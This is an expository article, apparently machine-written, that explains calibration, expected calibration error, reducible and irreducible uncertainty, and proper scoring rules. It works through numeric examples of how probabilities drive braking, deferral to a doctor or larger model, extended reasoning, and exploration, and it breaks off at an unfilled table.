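# Predictive uncertainty as a decision input: calibration, proper scoring rules, and when systems should ask for help or think longer

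## What predictive uncertainty is and which decisions use it

Predictive uncertainty is the doubt that remains about an outcome after a system has made its prediction. Most machine-learning systems express it as a predictive probability, or confidence, between 0 and 1 that an outcome will occur or that their own answer is right. A weather model may assign a probability of 0.3 to rain tomorrow, and an image classifier may assign 0.8 to its label being correct. Meteorologists were scoring probability forecasts by 1950. When a machine acts on its own predictions, the probabilities must also be good enough to guide its choice of action.

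Predictive uncertainty matters in decisions like the following four. A car's camera detects what may be a pedestrian or a shadow, and the control software has a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake. A delivery robot must choose between a route it has taken a hundred times and one it has never tried. The new route may be slower today, but trying it once would inform every later choice. A classifier that reads medical scans can either issue a diagnosis or pass the case to a doctor, which is called deferral. A language model can answer a hard question immediately or first generate several thousand more words of intermediate reasoning, which takes time, costs money and may not change the answer.

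Some medical decisions closely resemble deferral. Doctors can use a model called ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to decide whether to refer a patient to a cancer centre. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX as its worked example. As in the other decisions, the seriousness of the possible errors determines how high the probability must be to justify referral.

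### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is one of two ways a probability can be good. It means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 70% of the cases given a probability of 70% turn out true. If f(X) is the forecast for a case X, and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, perfect calibration means that P(Y = 1 | f(X)) = f(X). For a classifier with many labels, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses a weaker and more practical version that checks only the probability of the network's top-ranked label, so the event is that this label is correct.

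Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate cases where the event happens from cases where it does not, regardless of the probabilities' exact values. When the event is "the answer is right", discrimination is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Among all pairs of one case where the event happened and one where it did not, AUROC is the fraction in which the first case has the higher probability, with a tie counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking.

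Ten invented forecasts show how much the two can differ. Each row represents an object detected by a car's camera, and each system assigns a probability that the object is a real obstacle.

| Object | Real obstacle? | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | yes | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Cyclist | yes | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Stopped car | yes | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Fallen tree | yes | 40% | 55% | 80% |
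| Plastic bag | no | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| Shadow | no | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Steam | no | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Puddle | no | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Tyre mark | no | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Painted arrow | no | 40% | 30% | 0% |

System A assigns every object a 40% probability of being an obstacle, which is the base rate, the overall share of obstacles. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, because a pedestrian and a puddle get the same probability and the car must brake for everything or for nothing. Its AUROC is 0.5. More generally, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the constant forecast as an example of a perfectly calibrated model that need not be accurate about any particular case.

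System B ranks all four obstacles above all six harmless objects, so its AUROC is 1, but its probabilities are wrong. Every object it rates at 55% is an obstacle, and none of those at 30% are. Software that brakes at 20% or more would brake for all ten. An engineer who noticed this could raise the cut-off to 40% and get every case right, so a good ranking is useful even when the probabilities are wrong. Poor ranking is harder to fix. Remapping the probabilities while keeping their order can restore calibration, as Van Calster and colleagues explain, but it cannot improve discrimination. They also show that a high AUROC guarantees little on its own. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUROC would stay the same, but doctors following the model would advise against advanced surgery even for a woman at extremely high risk.

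System C has both calibration and discrimination. Of the five objects it scores at 80%, four are obstacles. None of those it scores at 0% are, and its AUROC is 0.92. The car brakes five times, once for a plastic bag. A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability, and it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Even perfect calibration describes only groups of cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a patient wants to know how reliable the result is for her. She may differ from the other patients who received the same probability. The strictest form of calibration requires the probabilities to match the frequencies for every combination of inputs, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unachievable in practice.

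### Expected calibration error

Most systems produce so many different probabilities that few cases share exactly the same one. Practitioners therefore sort the forecasts into bins, for instance 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on, and compare averages within each bin. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses bins of equal width in this way, both for a plot of accuracy against confidence, the reliability diagram, and for a single summary number, the expected calibration error (ECE):

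ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · |oₖ − pₖ|

Here n is the number of cases, nₖ is the number in bin k, oₖ is the share of those nₖ cases in which the event happened, and pₖ is the average forecast for those cases.

System B's ECE depends on how its forecasts are binned. With two bins split at 50%, the upper bin holds four cases with an average forecast of 0.55 and a frequency of 1, a gap of 0.45. The lower bin holds six cases with an average forecast of 0.30 and a frequency of 0, a gap of 0.30. The ECE is 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.36. With the same forecasts in a single bin, the average forecast and the frequency are both 0.40, so the ECE is zero because errors in opposite directions cancel within the bin.

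Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that binning can hide calibration error but never add any, as long as the true frequencies are known. In their extreme example, an event is certain for the middle half of the cases and impossible for the rest, while a model's forecasts rise steadily across the cases from just under 50% to just over it. Each forecast value occurs only with certain cases or only with impossible ones, so its true frequency is 0 or 1 and the calibration error without bins is 0.5. Splitting the forecasts into two bins at 50% puts equal numbers of certain and impossible cases in each bin, so the binned error is almost zero.

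Narrower bins hold fewer cases each, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) notes that when the sample is small, the estimated frequencies become poor. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) describes a further problem with language models that state their confidence in words or digits. Most of their answers carry one of two or three values, such as 95 or 100, so most bins are empty and a small shift in a bin boundary can move many cases into a different bin. Two ECE values are therefore comparable only when the binning and the sample are comparable. A low ECE also does not by itself show that the forecasts are useful, since System A has an ECE of zero.

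### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Equal probabilities can call for different actions. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a fair coin with a coin that lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. The right forecast for the next flip is 50% heads for both coins, but the forecasts for two flips together, called joint predictions, differ. With the fair coin, each of the four possible sequences has a probability of one quarter. With the other coin, two heads and two tails each have a probability of one half, and getting one of each is impossible.

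If a player earns a point for each head over ten flips, the best plan is to flip the unknown coin first, then keep flipping it if it lands heads or switch to the fair coin if it lands tails. This plan earns 7.25 points on average, compared with 5 for flipping only the fair coin. A player who had only the two 50% forecasts would have no reason to prefer either coin. The delivery robot has the same problem with its untried route.

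Doubt about the fair coin is irreducible, or aleatoric: it remains however much anyone learns, because the outcome itself varies. Doubt about the unknown coin is reducible, or epistemic, and one flip removes it. Information theory puts numbers on the split. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a 50% forecast of a single flip has an entropy of one bit. Let θ stand for whatever is unknown but learnable, such as the bias of the coin. Then

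H(y) = H(y | θ) + I(y; θ)

The first term on the right is the average entropy that would remain after learning θ, and the second, the mutual information, is the part that learning θ would remove. The fair coin has one bit in the first term and none in the second, and the unknown coin has the reverse. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer et al., 2026) gives this formula for models in general, with θ as the model's parameters. It also reports that the formula has been criticized, and uses a variance-based version for the reducible part.

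Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on the available sources of information. Two classes of object may look alike to a camera but quite different to radar, so adding a radar sensor can remove uncertainty that no amount of extra camera footage could. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make this point about adding features to a data set. They also give the example of the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether it means head or tail as about how a coin will land, but can look the word up in a dictionary.

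They also say the distinction can be ignored when a system must act immediately and cannot gather more information, because it then needs only the overall probability. A car with half a second left to act is close to this position. The distinction starts to matter when a system can refuse, delay or gather information. Passing a scan to a doctor helps if the doctor, or a test the doctor can order, supplies information the classifier lacked. The language model may instead need more computation. It is uncertain about the product of two long numbers only until it has worked out the answer, but no amount of reasoning will recover a date that appears in no document. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore treat a language model's intermediate text as a state whose certainty can change at each step.

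### Bayesian networks, ordinary networks and conformal prediction

A neural network computes its probabilities from the input using weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Bayesian inference over weights treats the right setting as unknown. It starts from a prior distribution over settings, uses the training data to turn this into a posterior distribution, and averages the settings' predictions in proportion to their posterior probability. Where plausible settings disagree about a new case, more data could resolve the disagreement, which therefore serves as a measure of reducible uncertainty. The exact calculation is infeasible for neural networks, so Bayesian neural networks rely on approximations. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) observe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that the quality of the resulting uncertainty estimates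 depends on the approximation and on the prior.

A non-Bayesian network has one fitted set of weights, or a few independently fitted sets, and no explicit probability distribution over them. With a single set, a forecast of 50% may come from an ambiguous image or from a lack of training data, and *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) stresses that the forecast doesn't distinguish between the two. The common compromise is a deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train several networks, five by default, from different random starts on the same data in shuffled order, and average the predicted probabilities. They present this as a non-Bayesian method, although Osband and colleagues list it among the approaches to Bayesian deep learning. Under either classification, an ensemble needs several ordinary training runs and no prior.

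All of these methods learn from past cases, so they are vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the cases a system was trained on and those it handles in use. For example, driving software trained on summer roads may have to handle snow. Calibration on the old cases does not guarantee calibration on the new ones. Ideally, predictions would become less confident as inputs become less familiar, but the definition of calibration does not require this.

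Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of any fitted model. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the object ahead. An engineer takes 99 held-out cases, which were not used in training, measures the error of the estimate in each, and sorts the errors by size. For a target of 90%, the 90th smallest error becomes the margin. If that error is two metres, every new estimate gets an interval of two metres either way. A bad model has larger errors and therefore gets wider intervals. For classification, the same procedure yields a set of labels instead of an interval. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such sets contain the truth at least 90% of the time, however bad the model, provided that new and held-out cases come independently from the same distribution.

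The guarantee is an average over cases like the held-out ones. If 80% of drives take place by day, with 97.5% of the intervals correct, and 20% by night, with 60% correct, the overall rate is 90%, which meets the guarantee. The average also runs over possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out cases, the rate that a given car achieves typically varies by about three percentage points around the target. Computing separate margins for day and night would extend the guarantee to each, but would require enough held-out cases of both.

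### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Mathematics can only partly establish whether ordinary networks supply probabilities fit for the four decisions. Decision theory derives the best action from a probability and a set of costs. This establishes what a probability has to be good for, but not whether any network produces one that is. Theorems about proper scoring rules identify the forecast that scores best under a training objective, but they do not show that a finite network trained on finite data learns to produce that forecast.

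Benchmarks measure the calibration and discrimination of particular models on particular test cases. Repeated tuning against a fixed dataset can inflate the results, which Osband and colleagues avoid by generating fresh cases from a known process. Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination and calibration don't show that a model can aid decisions about surgery, because neither measure includes the consequences of being wrong. Training experiments on language models can also identify causes, because researchers who change only the objective can attribute a change in confidence to the training, at least for the models and tasks they tried.

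In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true probabilities and can compute how much a system lost by acting on its own. Failure in a simple simulation is a serious warning, but success is only weak evidence that the system will work on a road or in a hospital. Controlled tests of systems that abstain, ask for help or stop thinking compare whole policies under known penalties. They can show that using confidence improved the outcome, given the test's assumptions about the helper or the penalty for computation. Field evidence doesn't rely on those assumptions, and it includes tired staff, unfamiliar inputs and real injuries. However, it seldom shows what would have happened if the same case had been handled differently, and an accident investigation can trace how one failure happened without establishing how often such failures occur.

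## Decision theory: how a probability becomes a choice

A probability leads to a choice once every combination of action and outcome has a cost. To find the expected cost of an action, multiply the cost of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. Decision theory recommends the action with the lowest total. If C(a, y) is the cost of taking action a when the outcome turns out to be y, the best action is the one that minimizes

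Σ_y P(y) · C(a, y)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that the best action may suit the less likely outcome. A bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one costs far more than annoying a customer.

### Braking for a possible obstacle

Suppose needless braking has a loss of 1, failing to brake for a real obstacle has a loss of 100, and correct decisions have a loss of 0. If p is the probability that the obstacle is real, braking has an expected loss of 1 − p and driving on has an expected loss of 100p. These are equal at p = 1/101, so the car should brake whenever p is above that value, which is just under 1%. At p = 0.03, the object is 97% likely to be harmless, but braking still has the lower expected loss, 0.97 compared with 3 for driving on.

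Suppose the true probability is 0.03 but the system assigns 0.005. That is below the threshold, so the car drives on. Over 1,000 such encounters, it fails to brake for about 30 real obstacles, for a total loss of 3,000. Braking every time would have given a loss of 970, so the wrong probability adds 2.03 per encounter. A system that assigned 0.30 to the same objects would be much further from the true probability but would incur no extra loss, because braking would still be the correct choice. Expected calibration error ranks the two systems in the wrong order, because it is 0.025 for the system that fails to brake and 0.27 for the one that brakes.

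If the forecast is calibrated, applying the threshold gives the car the best choice it can make with what the forecast can distinguish. How much loss remains depends on the forecast's discrimination. In the earlier table of ten objects, Systems A and C are both perfectly calibrated, but the car makes six needless stops with A and only one with C.

Meteorologists worked out the ancestor of this rule a century ago. Richardson (2003), in *Predictability and economic value*, traces their cost-loss model to a 1922 paper by Anders Ångström. A user can pay C for protection against bad weather, such as gritting a road, or risk a loss L if the bad weather comes. Protection costs C in either case, and going without costs pL on average, so the user should act when p exceeds C/L. Richardson also gives the threshold for four separate costs:

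p* = (C₁₂ − C₂₂) / (C₂₁ − C₂₂ + C₁₂ − C₁₁)

C₁₁ is the cost of acting when the event occurs and C₁₂ the cost of acting when it doesn't, while C₂₁ and C₂₂ are the corresponding costs of not acting. The car's costs give 1/101 instead of 1/100 because C₁₁, the cost of braking for a real obstacle, is set to zero.

Low thresholds are common in practice. The cost-loss ratios Richardson collects include 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for fueling aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. *GenCast* (2023), which presents a machine-learning weather model, focuses on ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather. Elkan notes that standard classifiers, built to maximize accuracy, implicitly use a threshold of 0.5.

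A system that outputs only "yes" or "no" has already applied a threshold. Richardson examined yes-or-no forecasts of rain five days ahead. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 saved up to 40% of what perfect forecasts would have saved them, but users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got no benefit. Probability forecasts let each user apply their own threshold, and they helped a much wider range of users.

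An overall score can hide this variation. For heavy rain, which occurred in about 2% of cases, the forecasts had a Brier skill score of only 0.06, where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 is perfect. Some users with low cost-loss ratios still got about 60% of the possible saving. The Brier skill score averages the benefit over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it gives little weight to users with very low thresholds, such as a car that brakes at 1%.

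The threshold can also vary between cases. In Elkan's card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. A car's threshold for braking should likewise be lower at motorway speed than in a car park, and higher when a lorry is close behind.

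Low thresholds make the base rate important too. Engineers often train a system on a larger share of rare events than it will meet in use, which inflates the probabilities it gives those events. Elkan proves a correction formula equivalent to multiplying the odds by a constant. If obstacles make up 40% of the training cases but 4% of the objects on the road, the constant is 1/16. A stated probability of 10% then becomes 0.7%, and the car should drive on. The correction assumes that obstacles and harmless objects each look the same in training and in use, so it covers only a simple kind of distribution shift.

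### Handing a case to a helper

A classifier reading a medical scan can refuse to decide. Chow derived the best rule for refusing in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If an error has loss L, refusing has loss c, and p is the probability that the classifier's top answer is right, then answering has an expected loss of L(1 − p), so the classifier should refuse when p is below 1 − c/L. With L = 10 and c = 0.5, the threshold is 0.95. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with L set to 1.

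As with braking, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a threshold of 0.8, where knowing whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96 would not change the decision. A system can therefore learn when to refuse without estimating exact probabilities. But a system fitted to one threshold may need refitting when the costs change, whereas a user with good probabilities only has to move the threshold.

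When some errors are worse than others, confidence in the top answer is a poor guide to whether a classifier should answer or refuse. The general rule, set out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), is to refuse when even the best available answer has a higher expected loss than refusing. Suppose that missing a cancer has a loss of 100, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and referring the scan to a doctor has a loss of 0.5. The classifier should then refer every scan with a predicted cancer probability between 0.5% and 50%. It should refer a scan with a 98% predicted probability of being healthy, because calling it healthy has an expected loss of 2. If the predicted probability of cancer is 55%, it should report cancer, which has an expected loss of 0.45.

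Chow's rule treats c as the whole cost of refusing, regardless of what happens to the case afterwards. In practice the doctor also makes mistakes. Return to the simpler setting where every error costs L, and let e be the doctor's error rate on the cases she receives. Asking her then costs c + eL on average, so the system should ask when

p < 1 − e − c/L

With L = 10, c = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the threshold is 0.90. If a classifier is 80% confident, its expected loss is 2 if it answers and 1 if it asks, so it should ask. If a queue raises c to 3, the threshold falls to 0.65. Asking the doctor about the same scan now has an expected loss of 3.5, so the classifier should answer alone, even though neither its accuracy nor the doctor's has changed. Robotaxis can create such a queue by all requesting remote help at once.

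Here e is the doctor's error rate on cases that are hard for the system, which may be much higher than her overall error rate. If she is wrong on 20% of them, the threshold with no queue is 0.75 instead of 0.90.

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study cascades, in which one model answers the easy cases and passes the rest to a model that takes more compute. This second model is the helper, and its reliability can vary from case to case. The best rule is to defer when the second model's chance of being right on a case exceeds the first model's by more than the penalty for asking, where one error has a penalty of 1. The first model's confidence is enough to decide when to defer if the second model is equally reliable on every case. More generally, it is enough if ranking the cases by the first model's chance of being right gives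 the same order as ranking them by that chance minus the second model's.

This condition can fail when the helper is a specialist. Suppose a doctor diagnoses common tumours with 98% accuracy and a rare type with 50%, with L = 10 and c = 0.5 as before. A classifier that is 85% sure about a common tumour should ask, because the expected loss is 0.7 if it asks and 1.5 if it answers. A classifier that is 60% sure about the rare type should answer, because the expected loss is 5.5 if it asks and 4 if it answers. No single confidence threshold produces both decisions, because any threshold that sends the 85% case to the doctor also sends the 60% case.

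Confidence can also mislead when the labels are noisy. If the recorded answer is effectively random, both models do no better than chance, and the first model's low confidence leads it to ask for help that cannot improve the result. Jitkrittum and colleagues name distribution shift as a third cause of failure. The system can't consult the helper on every case to find out which model is more reliable, because it is meant to limit how often the helper is used, so Jitkrittum and colleagues train a separate model on past cases to predict the helper's advantage.

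The same comparison extends to several experts. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, when asking carries no penalty, a system minimizes its errors by choosing its own best answer or an expert, whichever has the highest probability of being right.

All of these results assume that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes different thresholds for different classes. This makes sense if, for example, a classifier is overconfident about one type of tumour but not about the others.

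### Thinking longer

Statisticians studied when to stop gathering evidence well before anyone applied the question to language models. Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked on it during the Second World War as analysts at the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. Abraham Wald solved it with the sequential test, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). QuantEcon's online lecture *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works through a version with explicit losses.

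A tester wants to know which of two known distributions, f₀ or f₁, is producing a series of observations. She starts with a probability p that it is f₁, pays c for each observation and updates p by Bayes' rule. Wrongly choosing f₀ costs L₀ and wrongly choosing f₁ costs L₁. Her lowest achievable expected loss, J(p), satisfies

J(p) = min { p·L₀, (1 − p)·L₁, c + E[J(p′)] }

The first two terms are the expected losses from stopping now and choosing f₀ or f₁. The third is the cost of one more observation plus the expected loss after updating p to p′. Solving the equation gives two thresholds for p. The tester chooses f₀ when p is below the lower threshold, chooses f₁ when p is above the upper one, and keeps observing when p is between them.

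In QuantEcon's example, either error adds a loss of 25 and each observation adds 1.25, so the thresholds are 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated runs that started at p = 0.5, with f₀ as the truth, the tester made 2.82 observations on average and was right 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per observation made her stop earlier and err more often. If each observation adds 12.5 or more, observing is never worthwhile, because the expected loss from stopping immediately is at most 12.5, which occurs at p = 0.5. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average.

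Wald's tester knows both distributions, so she can calculate how informative the next observation is likely to be, but a language model has no such description of what its next thousand words of reasoning will reveal. The theory of metareasoning addresses the more general problem of deciding what to compute. In its standard reference, *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), Russell and Wefald defined the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this value as the expected improvement in the decision from computing now and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations. The system should stop and act when no computation has a positive value.

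Calculating this value exactly is usually infeasible, because it depends on every computation that might follow. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common approximation, which assumes that the system will act immediately after one more computation. If b is the system's current belief, b′ its belief after the computation and U(a | b) the expected value of action a, then

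one-step value = E[max_a U(a | b′)] − max_a U(a | b) − cost

A language model can be equally confident in its answers to two questions but have reason to think longer about only one of them. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 10 and further thought a loss of 1. The first question is a multiplication problem with two candidate answers, and the second asks how a particular coin landed, with no record of the result anywhere. The model gives each possible answer a probability of 50%, so answering either question now has an expected loss of 5. Working through the multiplication should raise one candidate to 90%, which cuts the expected loss from a wrong answer to 1. The value of computation is therefore 4 − 1 = 3, and the model should continue. Thinking about the coin leaves that expected loss at 5, so the value of computation is −1 and the model should answer at once.

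The expected rise to 90% applies to whichever answer ends up more probable. The probability of one particular candidate has no expected rise, because a predictable rise would be a reason to raise it now. If both candidates are equally likely to end at 90%, each has an expected final probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as its current probability.

Thinking may also change the probability without changing the decision. Suppose the model assigns an answer a probability of 90%, and more thought would move this to either 99% or 81% with equal chance. The model would give the same answer either way, so the extra thought has no benefit and still adds 1 to the loss. Similarly, a car that estimates a 20% probability of an obstacle should not wait for another camera frame that could only move the estimate to 10% or 30%, since both are far above the threshold of 1/101.

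The one-step approximation can stop too early. In a two-part calculation, the first part may leave both candidates at 50% and the second may decide between them. At the start, each part looks worthless on its own, although the two together may be well worth the computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) nevertheless reports that, in approximate planning, earlier one-step methods outperformed systems that did no metareasoning.

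*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to language models, treating pieces of intermediate reasoning as the computations. A practical stopping rule needs an estimate of the improvement expected from further reasoning. That estimate is a forecast and can be wrong. If a model predicts that it will be 90% accurate after thinking, we can check the prediction against how often it then answers such questions correctly.

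### Trying an untested option

Suppose the delivery robot has taken its familiar route 1,000 times and arrived on time 500 times. It has never taken the new route and has no reason to expect it to be better or worse, so it gives both routes a 50% chance of an on-time arrival. Like the earlier player with the unknown coin, it should try the new route if it has many deliveries left, but for a single delivery the choice doesn't matter.

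To represent the difference, the robot needs a distribution over each route's long-run success rate. The usual choice is a beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts an untried option at Beta(1, 1), which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then adds 1 to α after each success and 1 to β after each failure. The familiar route is therefore at Beta(501, 501). *Deep Bandits Show-Off* (2021) gives the formulas for the mean and variance:

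mean = α / (α + β), variance = αβ / [(α + β)²(α + β + 1)]

The success rate has a mean of 0.5 for both routes. Its standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 0.016 for the familiar route and 0.289 for the new one. This spread measures the reducible uncertainty about the success rate. The uncertainty about whether a single trip on the familiar route will be on time is almost entirely irreducible.

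Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses the whole distribution. Before each trip, the robot draws a success rate at random from each route's distribution, takes the route with the higher draw, and updates that route's distribution with the result. The chance that it picks a route therefore equals the probability that the route is the better one. At first, the robot picks the new route half the time. One on-time arrival there raises that chance to about 75%, and one late arrival lowers it to about 25%. After ten late arrivals and no on-time ones, the robot would pick the new route about once in 2,000 trips.

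*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) warns against sampling the outcome of the next trip instead of the success rate. Both routes have a 50% chance of an on-time arrival, so sampling outcomes would discard the only difference between them. The tutorial also gives an example in which Thompson sampling picks three options with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never tries the second option, because more information is very unlikely to show that it is the best choice.

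Upper confidence bound methods choose the option with the highest optimistic estimate. One version, described in *Online Learning* (2018), uses a high percentile of each option's beta distribution as the estimate. The 95th percentile is 0.526 for the familiar route and 0.95 for the new one, so the robot tries the new route. If it keeps arriving late on the new route, that route's estimate falls to 0.776 after one failure, 0.632 after two, and 0.527 after three, which is still slightly above the familiar route's. After four failures the estimate is 0.451, and the robot goes back to the familiar route.

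The same distribution gives an upper limit on the benefit of exploration. If the robot knew the new route's success rate without having to test it, and always used the better route, its average success rate would rise from 50% to 62.5%. Over 1,000 deliveries, that is 125 more on-time arrivals. The actual gain would be smaller because some deliveries would be late while the robot learned the rate.

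As with the two coins, the 50% forecasts alone contain none of this information. The new route's 50% can be perfectly calibrated, since half of the first trips across many untried routes may well succeed. But calibration on the next outcome doesn't measure how much that outcome would change the forecast, and that change is what makes a trial worthwhile.

### Known costs and other assumptions

All of these rules require someone to supply the costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) observes that the costs are usually unknown in practice. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) reports finding no decision tasks explicitly formulated as cost functions even in weather forecasting, where the theory has a long history. It therefore defines its own examples, such as deciding whether to protect plants from frost.

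Errors in the losses assigned to outcomes can matter as much as errors in the probabilities. If failing to brake has a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 1/1,001 and the car should brake at a probability of 0.005. Uncertainty about a loss is easier to handle than disagreement about it. A decision-maker who thinks a collision is equally likely to have a loss of 10 or 190, regardless of whether the obstacle is real, can use the average of 100. If a passenger, a manufacturer and a regulator assign different losses to the same collision, each has a different threshold, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

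Richardson shows that the same threshold formula works with utilities in place of money. Utilities are numbers that express how much a person prefers each outcome, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. To place an intermediate outcome on this scale, the person chooses between having it for certain and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. People who are averse to risk will protect themselves at a lower probability than C/L, because they weigh a large loss more heavily than its average cost.

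According to *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), C/L is the best threshold only if the forecast is perfectly calibrated. The study does not use C/L as a working threshold. Instead, for each cost-loss ratio, it reports the highest value that any of the thresholds it evaluated could have provided. That figure is an upper limit, because a road authority has to choose its threshold before it knows which one would have worked best.

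Finally, the basic rules treat each decision as separate, although one decision can affect others. A car that can wait for another camera frame before braking faces an optimal stopping problem, in which it must choose when to stop gathering evidence and act. A robotaxi that requests help can make every other car wait longer for it. Learning by trial and error also requires failures to be tolerable. A delivery service can risk a late parcel to learn about a route, but a car can't safely hit an obstacle to find out whether it is real.

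| Decision | Rule | What the system needs | Is the calibrated probability enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | Brake when p > 1/101 | Accuracy near the threshold | Yes, if the costs are known |
| Ask for help | Ask when p < 1 − e − c/L | Its own chance of being right and the helper's error rate on similar cases | Only with a known asking cost and a known, constant helper error rate |
| Think longer | Continue while the expected improvement exceeds the cost | The expected improvement from more computation | No |
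| Try an untested option | Sample from the possible success rates, or compare optimistic estimates | Reducible uncertainty about each option's success rate | No |

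## Mathematical results on proper scoring rules and calibration

The rules for braking and asking for help depend on correct probabilities, but a network is trained on outcomes, not true probabilities. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss computed from those outcomes. The accuracy of its probabilities depends first on whether the loss makes the true probability the best forecast, and then on how close training gets to that forecast.

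### Proper and improper scores

A scoring rule gives a penalty S(q, y) to a forecast q when the outcome is y. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is p·S(q, 1) + (1 − p)·S(q, 0). The rule is proper if, for every p, no forecast has a lower expected penalty than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. For the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, one line of algebra proves strict propriety:

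p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only (q − p)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The other term, p(1 − p), is the variance of the outcome.

Absolute error, |q − y|, is an improper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. If the forecaster's belief is below 50%, the best report is always zero. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) describes the same effect with many labels. If the penalty is the chance that a label drawn at random from the forecast is wrong, the best forecast puts all its probability on the most likely label.

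The log score is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected value, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), also has its only minimum at q = p. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in that it penalizes confident mistakes without limit. If a detected object turns out to be a real obstacle, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a log score of 2.3. A forecast of one in a million gets a Brier score of almost exactly 1 and a log score of 13.8, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite log score. The Brier score's upper limit of 1 is useful when developers combine a calibration reward with a reward for correct answers.

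The expected value of any proper score splits into two parts, as the Brier score's does. Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, call the unavoidable part the entropy and the rest the divergence, which measures how much worse the forecast scores than the true distribution would. They apply the split to forecasts of continuous quantities, where a score can be proper without being strictly proper. Squared error is an example, because it depends only on the forecast's mean. A car that forecasts a distance of 20 metres gets the same squared error whether it gives a spread of one metre or ten. The continuous ranked probability score is strictly proper and compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, so it also rewards an accurate spread.

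### What the Brier score adds together

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score of a set of forecasts splits into three parts. Group the cases by forecast, so that group k has nₖ of the n cases, forecast pₖ and event frequency oₖ, and let ō be the overall frequency. Then

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σₖ (nₖ/n)(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum measures calibration error, and smaller is better. The second, called resolution, measures how far the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate, and larger is better. The last part is the variance of the outcomes, which is the same for every forecaster. For the three systems that scored ten objects in the first section, the parts are as follows.

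| System | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
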